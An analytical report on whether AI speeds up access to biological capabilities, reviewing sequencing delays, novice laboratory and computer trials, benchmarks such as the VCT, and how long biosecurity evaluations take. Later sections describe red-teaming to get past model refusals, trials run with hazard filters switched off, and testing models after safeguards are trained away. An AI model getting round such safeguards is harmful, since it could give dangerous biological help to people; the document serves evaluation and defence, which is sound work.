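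The improvement in influenza submission times between 2019 and 2022 is less certain than it looks, because the two groups were selected differently. The 2019 group consists of samples collected that year and submitted by the following October, so even a December sample had nine months to arrive. The 2022 group consists of sequences submitted that year, whenever they were collected. Influenza had only recently returned to its usual level after the pandemic, so there were probably fewer old samples to submit late. That would shorten the average delay even if laboratories worked no faster. The Gryphon study of laboratory techniques has a similar truncation problem.

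Poorer countries face longer waits or have no sequencing at all. Pronyk and colleagues describe an assessment of 13 countries in which long delays between collecting a sample and reporting its sequence were the main obstacle to a timely response. They write that before COVID-19, low- and middle-income countries either lacked pathogen sequencing or used it mainly for research. They recommend that countries with very weak laboratories build up basic testing first.

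Institutions deliberately restrict work on smallpox, and only two laboratories may hold the virus. According to a later National Academies report, scientists published 43 more smallpox genomes in 2006, and genetic work since 1999 had been largely confined to the samples in Atlanta. Sequencing had become much cheaper by then, but that made little difference to anyone without permission to handle the samples.

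### How much a faster sequence helps

Speeding up one stage helps little if a slow one follows. WHO advisers choose the strains for an influenza vaccine about 12 months before the season peaks, because manufacturers need six to eight months to develop a vaccine in chicken eggs. The advisers rely partly on computer forecasts of which variants will be common a year later. Huddleston and Bedford reran such forecasts on data from 2005 to 2019, first assuming that sequences arrived after three months on average, then after one.

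For variants that made up at least a tenth of circulating viruses, faster sharing cut the typical error in estimating their current share from about six percentage points to three. It did not improve 12-month forecasts, which had an average error of 20 points with the longer delay and 21 with the shorter. Forecasting six months ahead instead of 12, which quicker vaccine production would allow, cut the average error from 20 points to 15. Faster sharing also cut the average error by one point for nine-month forecasts and by two points for both six-month and three-month forecasts.

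The forecasting model tends to overrate variants that are already common, which may partly explain the disappointing 12-month result. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using hindsight about which viruses had spread. This time, faster sharing improved the forecasts about a quarter as much as faster vaccine production did.

Health officials who investigate outbreaks work to shorter deadlines. In *Describing the outcomes and factors of using pathogen genomic results*, Ong, Zulfiqar and colleagues (2026) compared 11 cases from Australia and New Zealand, including food poisoning, tuberculosis and drug-resistant hospital bacteria. Results that arrived within a week were more likely to change what officials did, while those that took four weeks or more tended to confirm decisions officials had already made. In one investigation of melioidosis, a bacterial infection, officials had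 identified and closed off the source weeks before the genomic results supported their finding.

Most of the delays had ordinary causes. Tuberculosis bacteria take weeks to grow in the laboratory. Two programmes had too few trained staff to report on time, and another depended heavily on one person. Staff often had to match genomic and patient records by hand in a spreadsheet because the databases used different identifiers. Most programmes lacked steady government money. None of the 11 programmes had trouble with sequence quality.

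The one-week and four-week marks are rough. Ong and colleagues relied on documents and interviews, found some cases through colleagues, and could study only those whose organisers agreed. They found an association between speed and usefulness, but late results sometimes mattered too. The melioidosis investigation also revealed a new source of infection, which officials added to their guidelines and took into account when planning for a sporting event.

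Hospitals can sequence COVID-19 samples much faster when they organise themselves around quick results. Ong and colleagues cite turnaround times of up to 14 days for most samples, compared with a day and a half at one Queensland hospital that used the results to control infections. An AI model that interpreted sequences instantly might help such a hospital, but it would do much less for a laboratory that waits two months for its samples.

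### When oversight arrived

Policy reports on biosecurity often cite three viruses that specialists reconstructed: poliovirus (published in 2002), 1918 influenza (2005) and horsepox, a relative of smallpox (2018). The publication dates show that specialists had done the work by then, but not when less skilled people could do it. The cases are more useful as a record of how quickly oversight responded.

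When the poliovirus paper appeared, the United States had no national board to review research that could be misused. A National Academies committee led by the biologist Gerald Fink recommended one, and the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2004. The Congressional Research Service (2006) explains that some policymakers feared open publication could help adversaries.

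The 1918 influenza manuscripts were the first two papers the board reviewed, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. NIH's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* dates the review to September 2005. On 5 October the heads of two US health agencies announced that the board had unanimously endorsed publication; Fauci and Gerberding (2005) set out their reasons in *Unmasking the 1918 Influenza Virus*. The review therefore lasted at most five weeks, at the end of a project that had taken nine or ten years.

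Fauci and Gerberding argued that the findings would help scientists watch for dangerous changes in bird influenza, and that a worldwide ban on such research would be impossible to enforce. They may have been right, but the team had already done the work, so the board could advise only on whether to publish the results. The board's 2007 framework was meant to move scrutiny earlier by asking researchers to monitor their own and their colleagues' projects. Scientific American points out that this relied on local self-governance.

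The horsepox paper went through a different channel, a committee at *PLOS ONE*, the journal that published it. The committee reviewed the paper for potential misuse and approved it. Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov then cited the result in the old argument over whether to destroy the smallpox stocks. They say destruction would no longer remove the danger, and call for more work on tests, vaccines and treatments instead. Their institute keeps one of the two collections, so it has an interest in whether they are destroyed. Many scientists had expected the genome sequence to make destruction possible, but a quarter of a century later, advances in biology had given some of them a new argument against it. A reviewer in 1990 could hardly have foreseen this, even with more time.

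### What a few famous cases can support

The five genome histories mostly record the teams that finished first. About a dozen other teams were racing the Canadians to read the SARS genome, according to BioSpectrum. If 12 equally good teams started together, and each was equally likely to take any time between 10 and 40 days, a typical team would take 25 days, but the first would finish after about 12 on average. Judged by the winning time, the task would seem to take about half as long as it does for a typical team, even though no team was better than the others.

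These five cases do not give a reliable rate of progress. The time taken fell from one year in 1992 to two days in 2020, but the 1918 genome does not fit that trend, since it took nine or ten years and was finished after SARS. The cases differ in the state of the sample, the length of the genome, the urgency and the number of people at work, as well as in technology. With so few cases, the slope depends mainly on which ones an analyst includes and when the timing of each one starts.

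The famous cases mainly show what is possible. An expert team with a good sample, money and permission can now read a new virus's genome within days, so an AI model could speed up that step only a little for such a team. A model that repeats a genome already in a public database also does little to speed up access. It could still help people interpret the sequence, and public genomes provide training data for biological AI models.

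The times are longer or unknown for less advantaged groups. The Australian and New Zealand cases suggest a week to more than a month for a public health laboratory in a rich country, and half the world's shared influenza sequences from 2019 took more than 74 days. None of these figures covers novices. According to the Gryphon ratings, beginners could sequence short pieces of DNA in class by the early 1990s, but the genome histories give no date at which a beginner read a pathogen's whole genome alone or could do anything with the result.

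## Does access to information, including through AI, let people do the work?

Anyone can access a genome sequence once a database publishes it, but very few people could use it. AI models that answer questions about laboratory work might likewise provide information that few people can use. Tests so far have had mixed results. In a randomised trial in a real laboratory, beginners with AI models completed the central tasks no more often than beginners with only the internet. In a study using models of the same generation, AI more than tripled beginners' accuracy on computer-based biology problems.

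### What a written protocol leaves out

Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, two scholars of biological weapons programmes, make the best-known case for doubting that information is enough. They argue that much laboratory skill is tacit and stays with the people and teams who have practised it, so someone who obtains a protocol has only part of what its author knew. If they are right, publishing a method, or training a chatbot on it, hastens its use less than one would expect.

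For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of bench experience, who told her that the work is difficult and that AI may not change this much in the near term. According to a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, described in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, professional scientists use AI a great deal, but it helps them less in the laboratory.

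Even purely digital tools can be hard for an educated person to use. For Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a writer with a doctorate in neuroscience looked up a half-remembered protein in the public database of AlphaFold, a model that predicts protein shapes. The results were free and took seconds to find, but the writer understood little of them. A chatbot could have explained the terms, but the writer thought that doing anything with the answer would still have taken exhausting effort.

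In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak reply that "tacit knowledge" covers laboratory skills of very different difficulty, which they sort by how long a newcomer needs to learn them. They work at SecureBio, a non-profit that studies pandemic risks and tests AI models for biological dangers.

| Skill | Time to learn, by their estimate |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
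| Following a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common, documented failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures nobody has documented | Years |

They think the literature on tacit knowledge mostly covers the items at the bottom of this list, and that people wrongly apply its conclusions to those at the top. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and that about 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems.

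Experienced scientists estimated the times in the table, and nobody has measured them. The student numbers show that ordinary people can learn these skills, but most of those students had teachers and working equipment, as in the classes the Gryphon study counted.

Kits and paid services reduce the need for skill, as the Gryphon data show. Automation may reduce it further. According to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected the language model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory in 2026 and tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a standard protein. The cost of ingredients fell from $698 to $422 per gram. But people still had to keep the laboratory running, and a beginner doesn't have an automated laboratory.

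That leaves advice, which is what a chatbot mainly provides. Jasper Götting, a SecureBio researcher, told Transformer that there is a stark difference between getting everything put together by asking one question and searching for the pieces yourself and probably failing. Nobody in this debate denies that expert judgement takes years to acquire. The disagreement is over how much of it a given task requires and how much of the other things the task requires a model can supply, and a trial can test both.

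### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers' organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people around Boston. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of experience with the main techniques. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to a group with access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to a group with access to the internet alone.

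Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group. From June to August 2025, participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for four hours each weekday. They received safety training and a set of goals, but no protocols. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block hazardous requests switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

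The trial used five tasks to represent a longer virology project. Its main measure of success was whether participants completed three of these tasks, called the "core sequence". Four people with AI completed the core sequence, compared with five without.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell-culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
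| Completed the cell-culture task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the first row is one person, so it is no evidence that AI made people worse. The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing). If AI had no effect, a gap as large as the one in the second row would still occur about six times in 100. The gap in the third row is less likely to be chance, but people who attend regularly may differ from people who drop out.

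Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. It estimated that AI multiplies a beginner's chance of completing a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74, a reduction of about a quarter, to 2.62. The model gives an 85.5 per cent probability that AI improves a beginner's chance.

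The trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Its designers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to complete the core sequence, and outside forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. Because the actual success rate was so low, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and would have missed a tripling about one time in four. The lack of a significant difference means that AI did not transform beginners' results, but it may still have helped them.

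Partial progress suggests that AI helped a little. The researchers tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group got that far. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. Many of the gains came early, when people had to work out an approach and decide what they needed.

Participants' opinions fit the argument from tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what a technique looks like. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it came to think it would have helped them more. Heavy users of AI did no better at cell culture than light users.

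By the Gryphon ratings, mammalian cell culture took 40 years to reach beginners. Among the beginners without AI in the trial, more than half managed it in eight weeks, which supports that rating, but only about one in 15 completed the core sequence. Combining several techniques was much harder than carrying out the easiest one, even with the laboratory and materials provided.

Outside a trial, beginners would also have to find a laboratory, obtain materials and join the steps together, which Hong and colleagues left out. But beginners might also have more than eight weeks and better models. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop AI, helped pay for the trial and advised on its design, but had no authority over the design. The researchers registered their main measures before participants started work.

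### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports what researchers from SecureBio and RAND, a policy research institute, learned about why so few participants succeeded from the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. The researchers concentrated on a DNA assembly task. It began with planning that participants could do entirely on a computer, so a language model should have been most useful at that stage.

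Only 12 of the 77 people in the AI group completed this task. The notebooks showed that only 29 had gone to the bench with a plan that could work, which makes the bench success rate 41 per cent. The original records had suggested a rate of about 21 per cent, which seemed to confirm that hands-on skill was the obstacle. That lower rate was based on the 56 people who asked for the right materials, out of 60 who requested any, but many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones.

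The 41 per cent is probably too high for the whole group, because people who planned correctly may have been more capable in general. Rodriguez and colleagues call it an upper figure partly for that reason. It still changes the interpretation of the trial. If all 60 people had planned correctly and 41 per cent of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, twice the actual number, with no improvement in anyone's manual skill.

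Hong and colleagues also noticed the bad advice. Their AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but its requests were correct about as often. Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The trial therefore measured the AI of mid-2025, and the models' weaknesses caused some of the difficulty that seemed to come from the beginners' inexperience.

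### The same generation of models, without the bench

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Ten people without scientific or technical training answered written questions over two months, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. Another 47 people, who had technical training and could program, were split between the two conditions and typically did one long task each, with up to 13 hours allowed for some tasks. The models included several that Hong and colleagues also used, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

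AI raised accuracy about 3.4-fold, from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. The paper's summary describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, and Chan and colleagues repeat the figure, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of a right answer with and without AI (about 5 to 95 without it), so it exaggerates the change in accuracy. The odds ratio's 95 per cent range is 2.63 to 6.87, well above the value of 1 that would mean no effect.

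The group that answered the written questions was small and made up mostly of paid staff. Some participants had experience testing language models, so they were new to biology but not necessarily to AI. Participants also knew when they were using AI, which may have affected their effort.

One of the question sets was the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio designed to measure how well someone can troubleshoot virology experiments. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* explains that the test's writers aimed for practical questions whose answers nobody could find online, and that many questions explicitly rely on tacit knowledge. The full test has 279 questions, 172 of them with images, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

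VCT scores are easy to misread because the marking is strict. In the version that Zhang and colleagues used, each question has four to ten statements, and an answer counts as correct only if the person or model identifies every true statement and no false ones. Someone who judges 80 per cent of statements correctly would get about a third of five-statement questions right (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

As an illustration, the next table converts scores into accuracy per statement, assuming for simplicity that every question has five statements and that mistakes are independent. The last row comes from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), which covers the flagship model that OpenAI released in November 2026. The other rows come from Zhang and colleagues.

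| Who answered | Questions fully right | Implied accuracy per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners with the internet | 5.1% | 55% |
| Experts with the internet | 22.2% | 74% |
| Beginners with mid-2025 AI | 27.7% | 77% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra alone | about 61% | 91% |

Without AI, beginners did little better than if they had tossed a coin for each statement. With it, they scored slightly higher than experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. Other sources put the experts' score between 21 and 22 per cent, depending on which questions they include.

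The advantage of using AI varied by subject. On a test about human pathogens, beginners with AI scored 41.3 per cent, compared with 10.4 per cent for beginners without it and 31.0 per cent for experts. On molecular biology, experts scored higher than beginners with AI, 32.5 per cent to 25.3 per cent.

AI made no clear difference on one long virology problem, where beginners scored 53.4 per cent with it and 58.2 per cent without. Everyone working on that problem had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this removed most of AI's advantage, because participants no longer needed help finding it. The explanation is plausible but untested. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions, and some models refused to answer. If the explanation is right, much of AI's benefit on other problems came from finding and combining information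 that was already public.

Models working alone often scored higher than beginners who were using them. Many participants checked a model's answer or hesitated between two models, and those who deferred to AI more tended to score higher. When participants with AI said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45 per cent of the time.

### Why these results can all be true

The laboratory trial and the computer study tested similar models at about the same time, so progress in AI cannot explain why their results differ. A more likely explanation is that each correct answer in a question set earns credit separately, while a laboratory project fails if any essential step fails.

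A trial that measures overall success can miss a large improvement in planning. Suppose a project has a planning stage and a bench stage. AI doubles the share of beginners who plan correctly, from 40 to 80 per cent, but only one in ten of those then succeeds at the bench. A test of planning alone would show a large effect, but overall success rises only from 4 to 8 per cent. With 77 people in each group, that means about three successes without AI and six with it, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide.

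In the same example, if practice, kits or better demonstrations raised bench success to five in ten, the same AI would raise overall success from 20 to 40 per cent. The rate would still double, but 20 more people in every 100 would succeed instead of four. AI and easier laboratory work therefore increase each other's effects, and a trial that finds little benefit today may not predict the benefit once techniques become simpler.

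Question sets also give beginners help they would not have in practice. Experts write the questions, using the right technical terms and including the relevant details. In a laboratory, a beginner has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it and recognise a bad answer. Hong and colleagues think this may be why benchmark scores overstate how much beginners gain, and why other studies have found larger benefits for trained researchers. Their own comparison of participants with more and less biology experience found no clear difference, but nearly all were beginners and the comparison covered only cell culture.

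The question sets are still relevant to safety because they show that a model can supply much of the knowledge that used to require an expert. The trial found that, in 2025, getting this knowledge from a model did not greatly increase the number of beginners who could complete a demanding sequence of tasks. Completing those tasks also takes manual skill, patience and equipment.

### Higher scores since 2025

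Models have improved since the laboratory trial. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher on the VCT than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and slightly higher on human pathogens, but lower on molecular biology and on a test of highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio called these "mixed changes" rather than a step change. The model was already so far above the expert score that a few more points are weak evidence of what a beginner could do with it.

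SecureBio tracks the longer trend with its Bio Capabilities Index, which combines several tests into one score. The tests range from troubleshooting laboratory work to writing code that operates laboratory machines. Using the same method as Epoch AI's index of general capability, SecureBio estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so models can be compared even if they took different tests. SecureBio reports a clear rise in scores across successive generations of models.

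SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that some newer models score lower on the index than older ones from the same family because their developers trained them to decline risky questions. The VCT figure of 61 per cent, by contrast, excludes refused questions. Both approaches are useful. Counting refusals as failures better reflects what the public gets from a hosted model with working safeguards, while excluding them better reflects what the model could provide if its safeguards failed, or if someone removed them after the developer published the weights.

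An index can also keep rising after some of its tests have stopped being useful. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyzed test items statistically in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* and found that many no longer distinguish between models. Recent improvements were concentrated in difficult items that the researchers considered relevant to real risks. This is more worrying than gains on easy items would be, but the relevance remains theoretical until someone compares the items with laboratory results.

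AI agents do less well on tests closer to daily laboratory work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from the records of drug-discovery and genomics laboratories, gave agents everything the scientists had known at the time, and asked what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41 per cent of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, though a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge.

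This resembles the skills at the bottom of SecureBio's list, where judgement takes a person years to develop. But there were only 20 tasks, each agent tried each task only once, and a scientist's real decision is not always the best one. Reilly and colleagues also work for a company that seeks partners for this kind of testing. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a larger test in November 2026, with 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI argued that earlier tests, which used images chosen for scientific papers, may miss the ambiguity of ordinary results.

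No published laboratory trial of beginners appears to have used models from 2026, so the best evidence on how beginners perform in the lab is more than a year older than the best models. The error analysis by Rodriguez and colleagues suggests that a new trial could find a larger effect.

### What developers can conclude about thresholds

AI developers have policies that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called a threshold. Biological thresholds are difficult to apply because tests of a model don't show whether people could cause harm with its help. Testers can watch a model find and exploit a software flaw by itself, but in biology people must still do physical work. SecureBio therefore expects danger to increase along a spectrum, with no single clear line.

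Developers have still had to decide how to release their models. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's own trials found that AI notably improved beginners' performance on planning-type tasks related to biological weapons. This result contributed to the company's decision to release Claude Opus 4 in 2025 under stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3. Such trials have typically involved only eight to ten people, so they are a better basis for precaution than for a precise estimate.

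Developers' reports from 2026 cover more kinds of test. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three that OpenAI reported for the model. In one, the model has to predict the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments, and in another it has to invent new computational methods. The third measures how much of a simulated laboratory project it can carry out alone. The simulation comes closest to practical work, but it includes problems such as contaminated samples only if someone programs them in.

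*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, ranks that developer's model among the best on the VCT questions without images. It also states that the test measures relevant knowledge rather than the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. The same is true of any question set. A high score can justify a laboratory trial or stronger safeguards, but it cannot show that a beginner would succeed. A low score would be more informative, because a model that doesn't know the answers cannot pass them on.

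*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews how far these measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. Some of the gap is unavoidable because nobody can run a trial of the actual harm. The rest could shrink if more researchers ran laboratory trials with harmless tasks, as Hong and colleagues did.

### Genome models

These tests all evaluated language models, and biological AI models need separate evidence. In August 2026, *Science* published a study in which researchers from Stanford and the Arc Institute used AI to design complete virus genomes. Sixteen of the designs became working viruses, all of which infect bacteria and could eventually help treat infections. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* identifies the models as Evo 1 and Evo 2.

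The study shows that a genome model can produce whole designs that work. But the researchers were specialists, and they still had to choose, make and test the designs. Viruses that infect bacteria are also much easier to study safely than viruses that infect people. The model therefore extends what experts can do, as Sandbrink predicted for this kind of tool, but the study doesn't show how soon beginners could do the same.

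Evo 2's developers excluded data on viruses that infect humans from its training, to limit what the model could do with them. Scale AI reports that the exclusion was incomplete, but the model's predictions about these viruses are still weak and unreliable. On one measure, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless, it scored about 0.2. The exclusion may have helped keep performance low.

Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* describes a database in which fewer than 3 per cent of biological AI models had any safeguard, whether filtered data, a risk evaluation, refusals or controlled access. The most capable models tended to have more safeguards. Many biological models are too narrow to need them, which makes the low figure less alarming, but it still means that biological models are rarely tested before release.

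Language models could make these tools easier to use. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, told Transformer that he expects people to ask AI agents biological questions within a few years. The agents would run the specialised tools and explain the results in ordinary language, so users would not need to read the raw output. Beginners might therefore be able to use a genome model once a capable agent appears, and evaluating either model alone would not show what people could do with both.

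### From better results to earlier access

No study found so far measures AI's effect on the diffusion interval. The closest direct measurement of time is the six days that AI saved on cell culture in an eight-week trial. That figure measures how quickly individuals learned one task, not how many years sooner a group of people gained an ability. Multiplying it by the number of tasks in a project would be meaningless.

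An uplift ratio could be turned into years if analysts knew how fast beginners would have improved without AI. Suppose better kits, videos and courses raise the success rate of unaided beginners by a constant proportion each year. The time saved is then the number of years they would need to reach the success rate that AI provides now:

years saved = ln(uplift) ÷ ln(1 + yearly improvement)

The table applies this formula to the estimate from Hong and colleagues and to both ends of its range. The yearly improvements are invented, so the results are only illustrative.

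| Yearly improvement without AI | Uplift 0.74 | Uplift 1.42 | Uplift 2.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 years lost | 7 years saved | 20 years saved |
| 10% | 3 years lost | 4 years saved | 10 years saved |
| 20% | 2 years lost | 2 years saved | 5 years saved |

The same trial result is compatible with anything from a loss of six years to a gain of 20. Part of that range comes from uncertainty about the uplift, and the rest from not knowing how much beginners would otherwise improve each year. If they would have improved slowly, a modest uplift can equal many years of improvement. Under the Gryphon forecasts, the time saved on new techniques would be at most about four years.

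The answer also depends on who counts as having access. Five people in the internet-only group completed the core sequence, so AI did not make the work possible any sooner for the most capable beginners with a laboratory and materials. A typical beginner still could not complete it, with or without AI. AI may have changed the number of people between those extremes, but the trial was too small to measure that.

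Researchers could estimate the missing rate by repeating the internet-only half of the trial every year, with the same tasks and similar recruits. They would have to start soon, because an internet without AI is already hard to provide. Hong and colleagues had to block the AI summaries in search engines, and four people in the internet-only group admitted using AI tools anyway.

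## How long does each kind of biosecurity test take?

A question set can give a score for a new model within a day. Active Site's laboratory trial needed eight weeks of sessions in the summer of 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results almost six months after the last session. Most of the difference comes from how much work people have to do once the model is ready. The table lists the tests roughly from quickest to slowest, except that safeguard tests come last because they need the finished product. The estimates rest on assumptions explained below.

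| Kind of test | Running time | Work that can start before the final model exists |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets marked by a computer | Hours (estimate) | Writing questions, measuring how well people do |
| Agent tasks on a computer | Hours to days (estimate) | Building the tasks, measuring how well people do |
| Answers graded by experts | Days to weeks (estimate) | Recruiting graders, agreeing how to mark |
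| Expert red-teaming | No natural end | Recruiting testers, practising on older models |
| Studies of beginners at a computer | One or two days to two months | Recruitment, training, ethical review |
| Laboratory trials | Eight weeks in the largest one | Pilot runs, recruitment, ethical review |
| Tests of safeguards | Depends on how many repairs follow | Collecting test requests, trying out filters |

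### Tests that a computer can mark

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of speed. At the fastest level, software does everything, so evaluators can test many models and repeat the test under different settings. At the middle level, one AI model grades another's answers, which works only if someone has checked that the grading model's scores are reliable. At the slowest level, experts score the results by hand. Liu and colleagues call this the worst case and advise evaluators who can't avoid it to write an unambiguous marking scheme.

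Question sets mostly belong to the fastest level. They measure what a model knows and how well it diagnoses problems that somebody else has described. Ten runs of a 300-question test, for example, would produce 3,000 answers. If each answer took two minutes and 50 ran at once, the model would finish in two hours, and marking would add almost no time. Preparation takes far longer because experts have to write the questions and check the answer key, but they can do this before the new model exists and reuse the questions afterwards.

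ABC-Bench has three agent tasks, which a model completes using software tools. In the first, the model designs DNA fragments that fit together, and in the second, it writes code for a laboratory robot that moves liquids. The third concerns the screening of DNA orders, and Liu and colleagues withheld its instructions for safety reasons. A program checks each result against fixed criteria. Each task has up to ten variants, and the team ran each variant ten times per model, for at most 300 attempts. If each attempt took an hour and 30 ran at once, 300 attempts would take ten hours.

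The team also had to measure how well people do on the three tasks. Biologists with a doctorate or equivalent experience spent 175 hours on them, with a limit of five hours for each task. That would be more than four working weeks for one person, but the biologists could work at the same time. Evaluators can reuse the human scores for each new model as long as the tasks stay the same.

Biological AI models need different tests because many of them produce sequences or structures and cannot answer questions in ordinary language. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) recommends reusing tests that developers already run to measure performance. One collection, ProteinGym, has 217 sets of laboratory measurements showing how changes to a protein affect its function. Evaluators can compare a model's predictions with these measurements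 without new lab work.

Developers still have to plan some comparisons before training. ESM3's developers compared a version of the protein model trained with worrying viral data to one trained without it, to see whether leaving the data out would weaken predictions about viral proteins. A developer that thinks of this comparison only after training would have to train a second model.

### When experts have to read the answers

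A written plan can show more about how much a model would help in practice than a multiple-choice score can, but someone has to grade it. In a letter to the US standards agency NIST, Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan (2024) of SecureBio warned that grading open-ended answers would take a lot of labour, and suggested having AI models do it.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much labour a test can take. Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights asked people with little scientific training to plan hypothetical attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some used an unreleased model, and others an ordinary search engine. At least two technical experts and two experts in security or terrorism then graded each plan, without knowing whether its author had used the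 model. When the graders disagreed too much, one or two more people graded the plan.

The biology part produced 184 plans and therefore between 736 and 1,104 gradings. Twelve biology experts shared the technical half, or at least 31 plans each. This would take them about four working days at one hour per plan, or more than two weeks at three hours per plan. More graders would shorten this, but few people have the right expertise, and a larger group may mark less consistently.

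Gupta and colleagues say the cost of expert grading is an obstacle to larger studies. They suggest that AI systems could give provisional scores for experts to check, once AI scores have been carefully compared with grades given entirely by people. That comparison also takes time, but developers could do it on old plans while they were still training the new model.

In red-teaming, experts instead question the model themselves and can change their approach when one fails. Esvelt and colleagues recommend testers with varied levels of skill, because a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. They also want exercises to have enough structure to be compared but leave testers room to be inventive. Gupta and colleagues point out that red-teaming can prove that a dangerous ability exists but is a poor way to measure how much a model helps people in general.

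Testers who have found nothing can always try something else, so red-teaming has no obvious stopping point. For example, if a team would need ten working days on average to find a weakness, with the same chance of success every day, it would miss the weakness 61 per cent of the time in one working week and 14 per cent of the time in four. Four teams working for one week would do as well as one team working for four weeks if their efforts were independent, but people with similar training tend to try similar things.

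### Studies with beginners

Beginners in the Amazon study wrote their plans in one day, or two if they also revised a plan. Recruiting them took more work. The organisers invited more than 7,000 people, and over 2,000 registered. Staff checked each registration by hand, and the study ended up with 527 usable participants, 139 of them in biology.

The second day let the researchers measure two kinds of uplift. One group planned without the model and revised their plans with it the next day, which showed whether the model could improve existing work. The researchers also compared people who had the model from the start with people who never had it, which showed whether it helped people start a plan. Gupta and colleagues found that a model can help with one of these tasks and hurt the other, so a study that drops the second day to save time may miss one of the effects.

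Longer computer studies can cover more subjects. Zhang and colleagues took two months to put ten beginners through their written questions, although they could run much of this work in parallel with other people's long tasks.

Some of the waiting in a laboratory trial is unavoidable. Hong and colleagues ran 39 four-hour sessions, and participants could begin some tasks only after succeeding at an earlier one. Cells also need time to grow, which extra staff can't shorten. Before the first session, the team had to run pilot tests, get ethics board approval, recruit participants and train them in safety and in using AI. A developer running its own trial could see its results sooner than the public saw these, because the six months after the trial included writing the paper and getting an advisory board to authorise publication.

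Researchers can save time by testing the comparison group first, because people without AI don't need the new model. In the Amazon study, 90 of the 139 biology participants spent their first day working without it. But if one group finishes months before the other, something else may change in between, such as the quality of search results. Early grading could also reveal which group a plan came from. Hong and colleagues mixed samples from both groups before assessment so that staff could not guess the group from the timing. Researchers who test the comparison group early should therefore wait to grade the results until both groups have finished, although this means they save less time.

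### Tests of safeguards

Safeguard tests check whether refusals, filters and other protections work. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security counts both red-teaming to get past a model's refusals and comparisons like the one for ESM3 as safeguard tests. Esvelt and colleagues recommend testing a model both with its safeguards and after further training has removed them. If only the version with safeguards looks safe, they suggest the developer may need to keep the weights private.

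Developers can measure the unprotected model's abilities while engineers are building the filters. The final safeguard tests have to wait for the complete system, because a filter that works well on one model may miss harmful answers that another model phrases differently.

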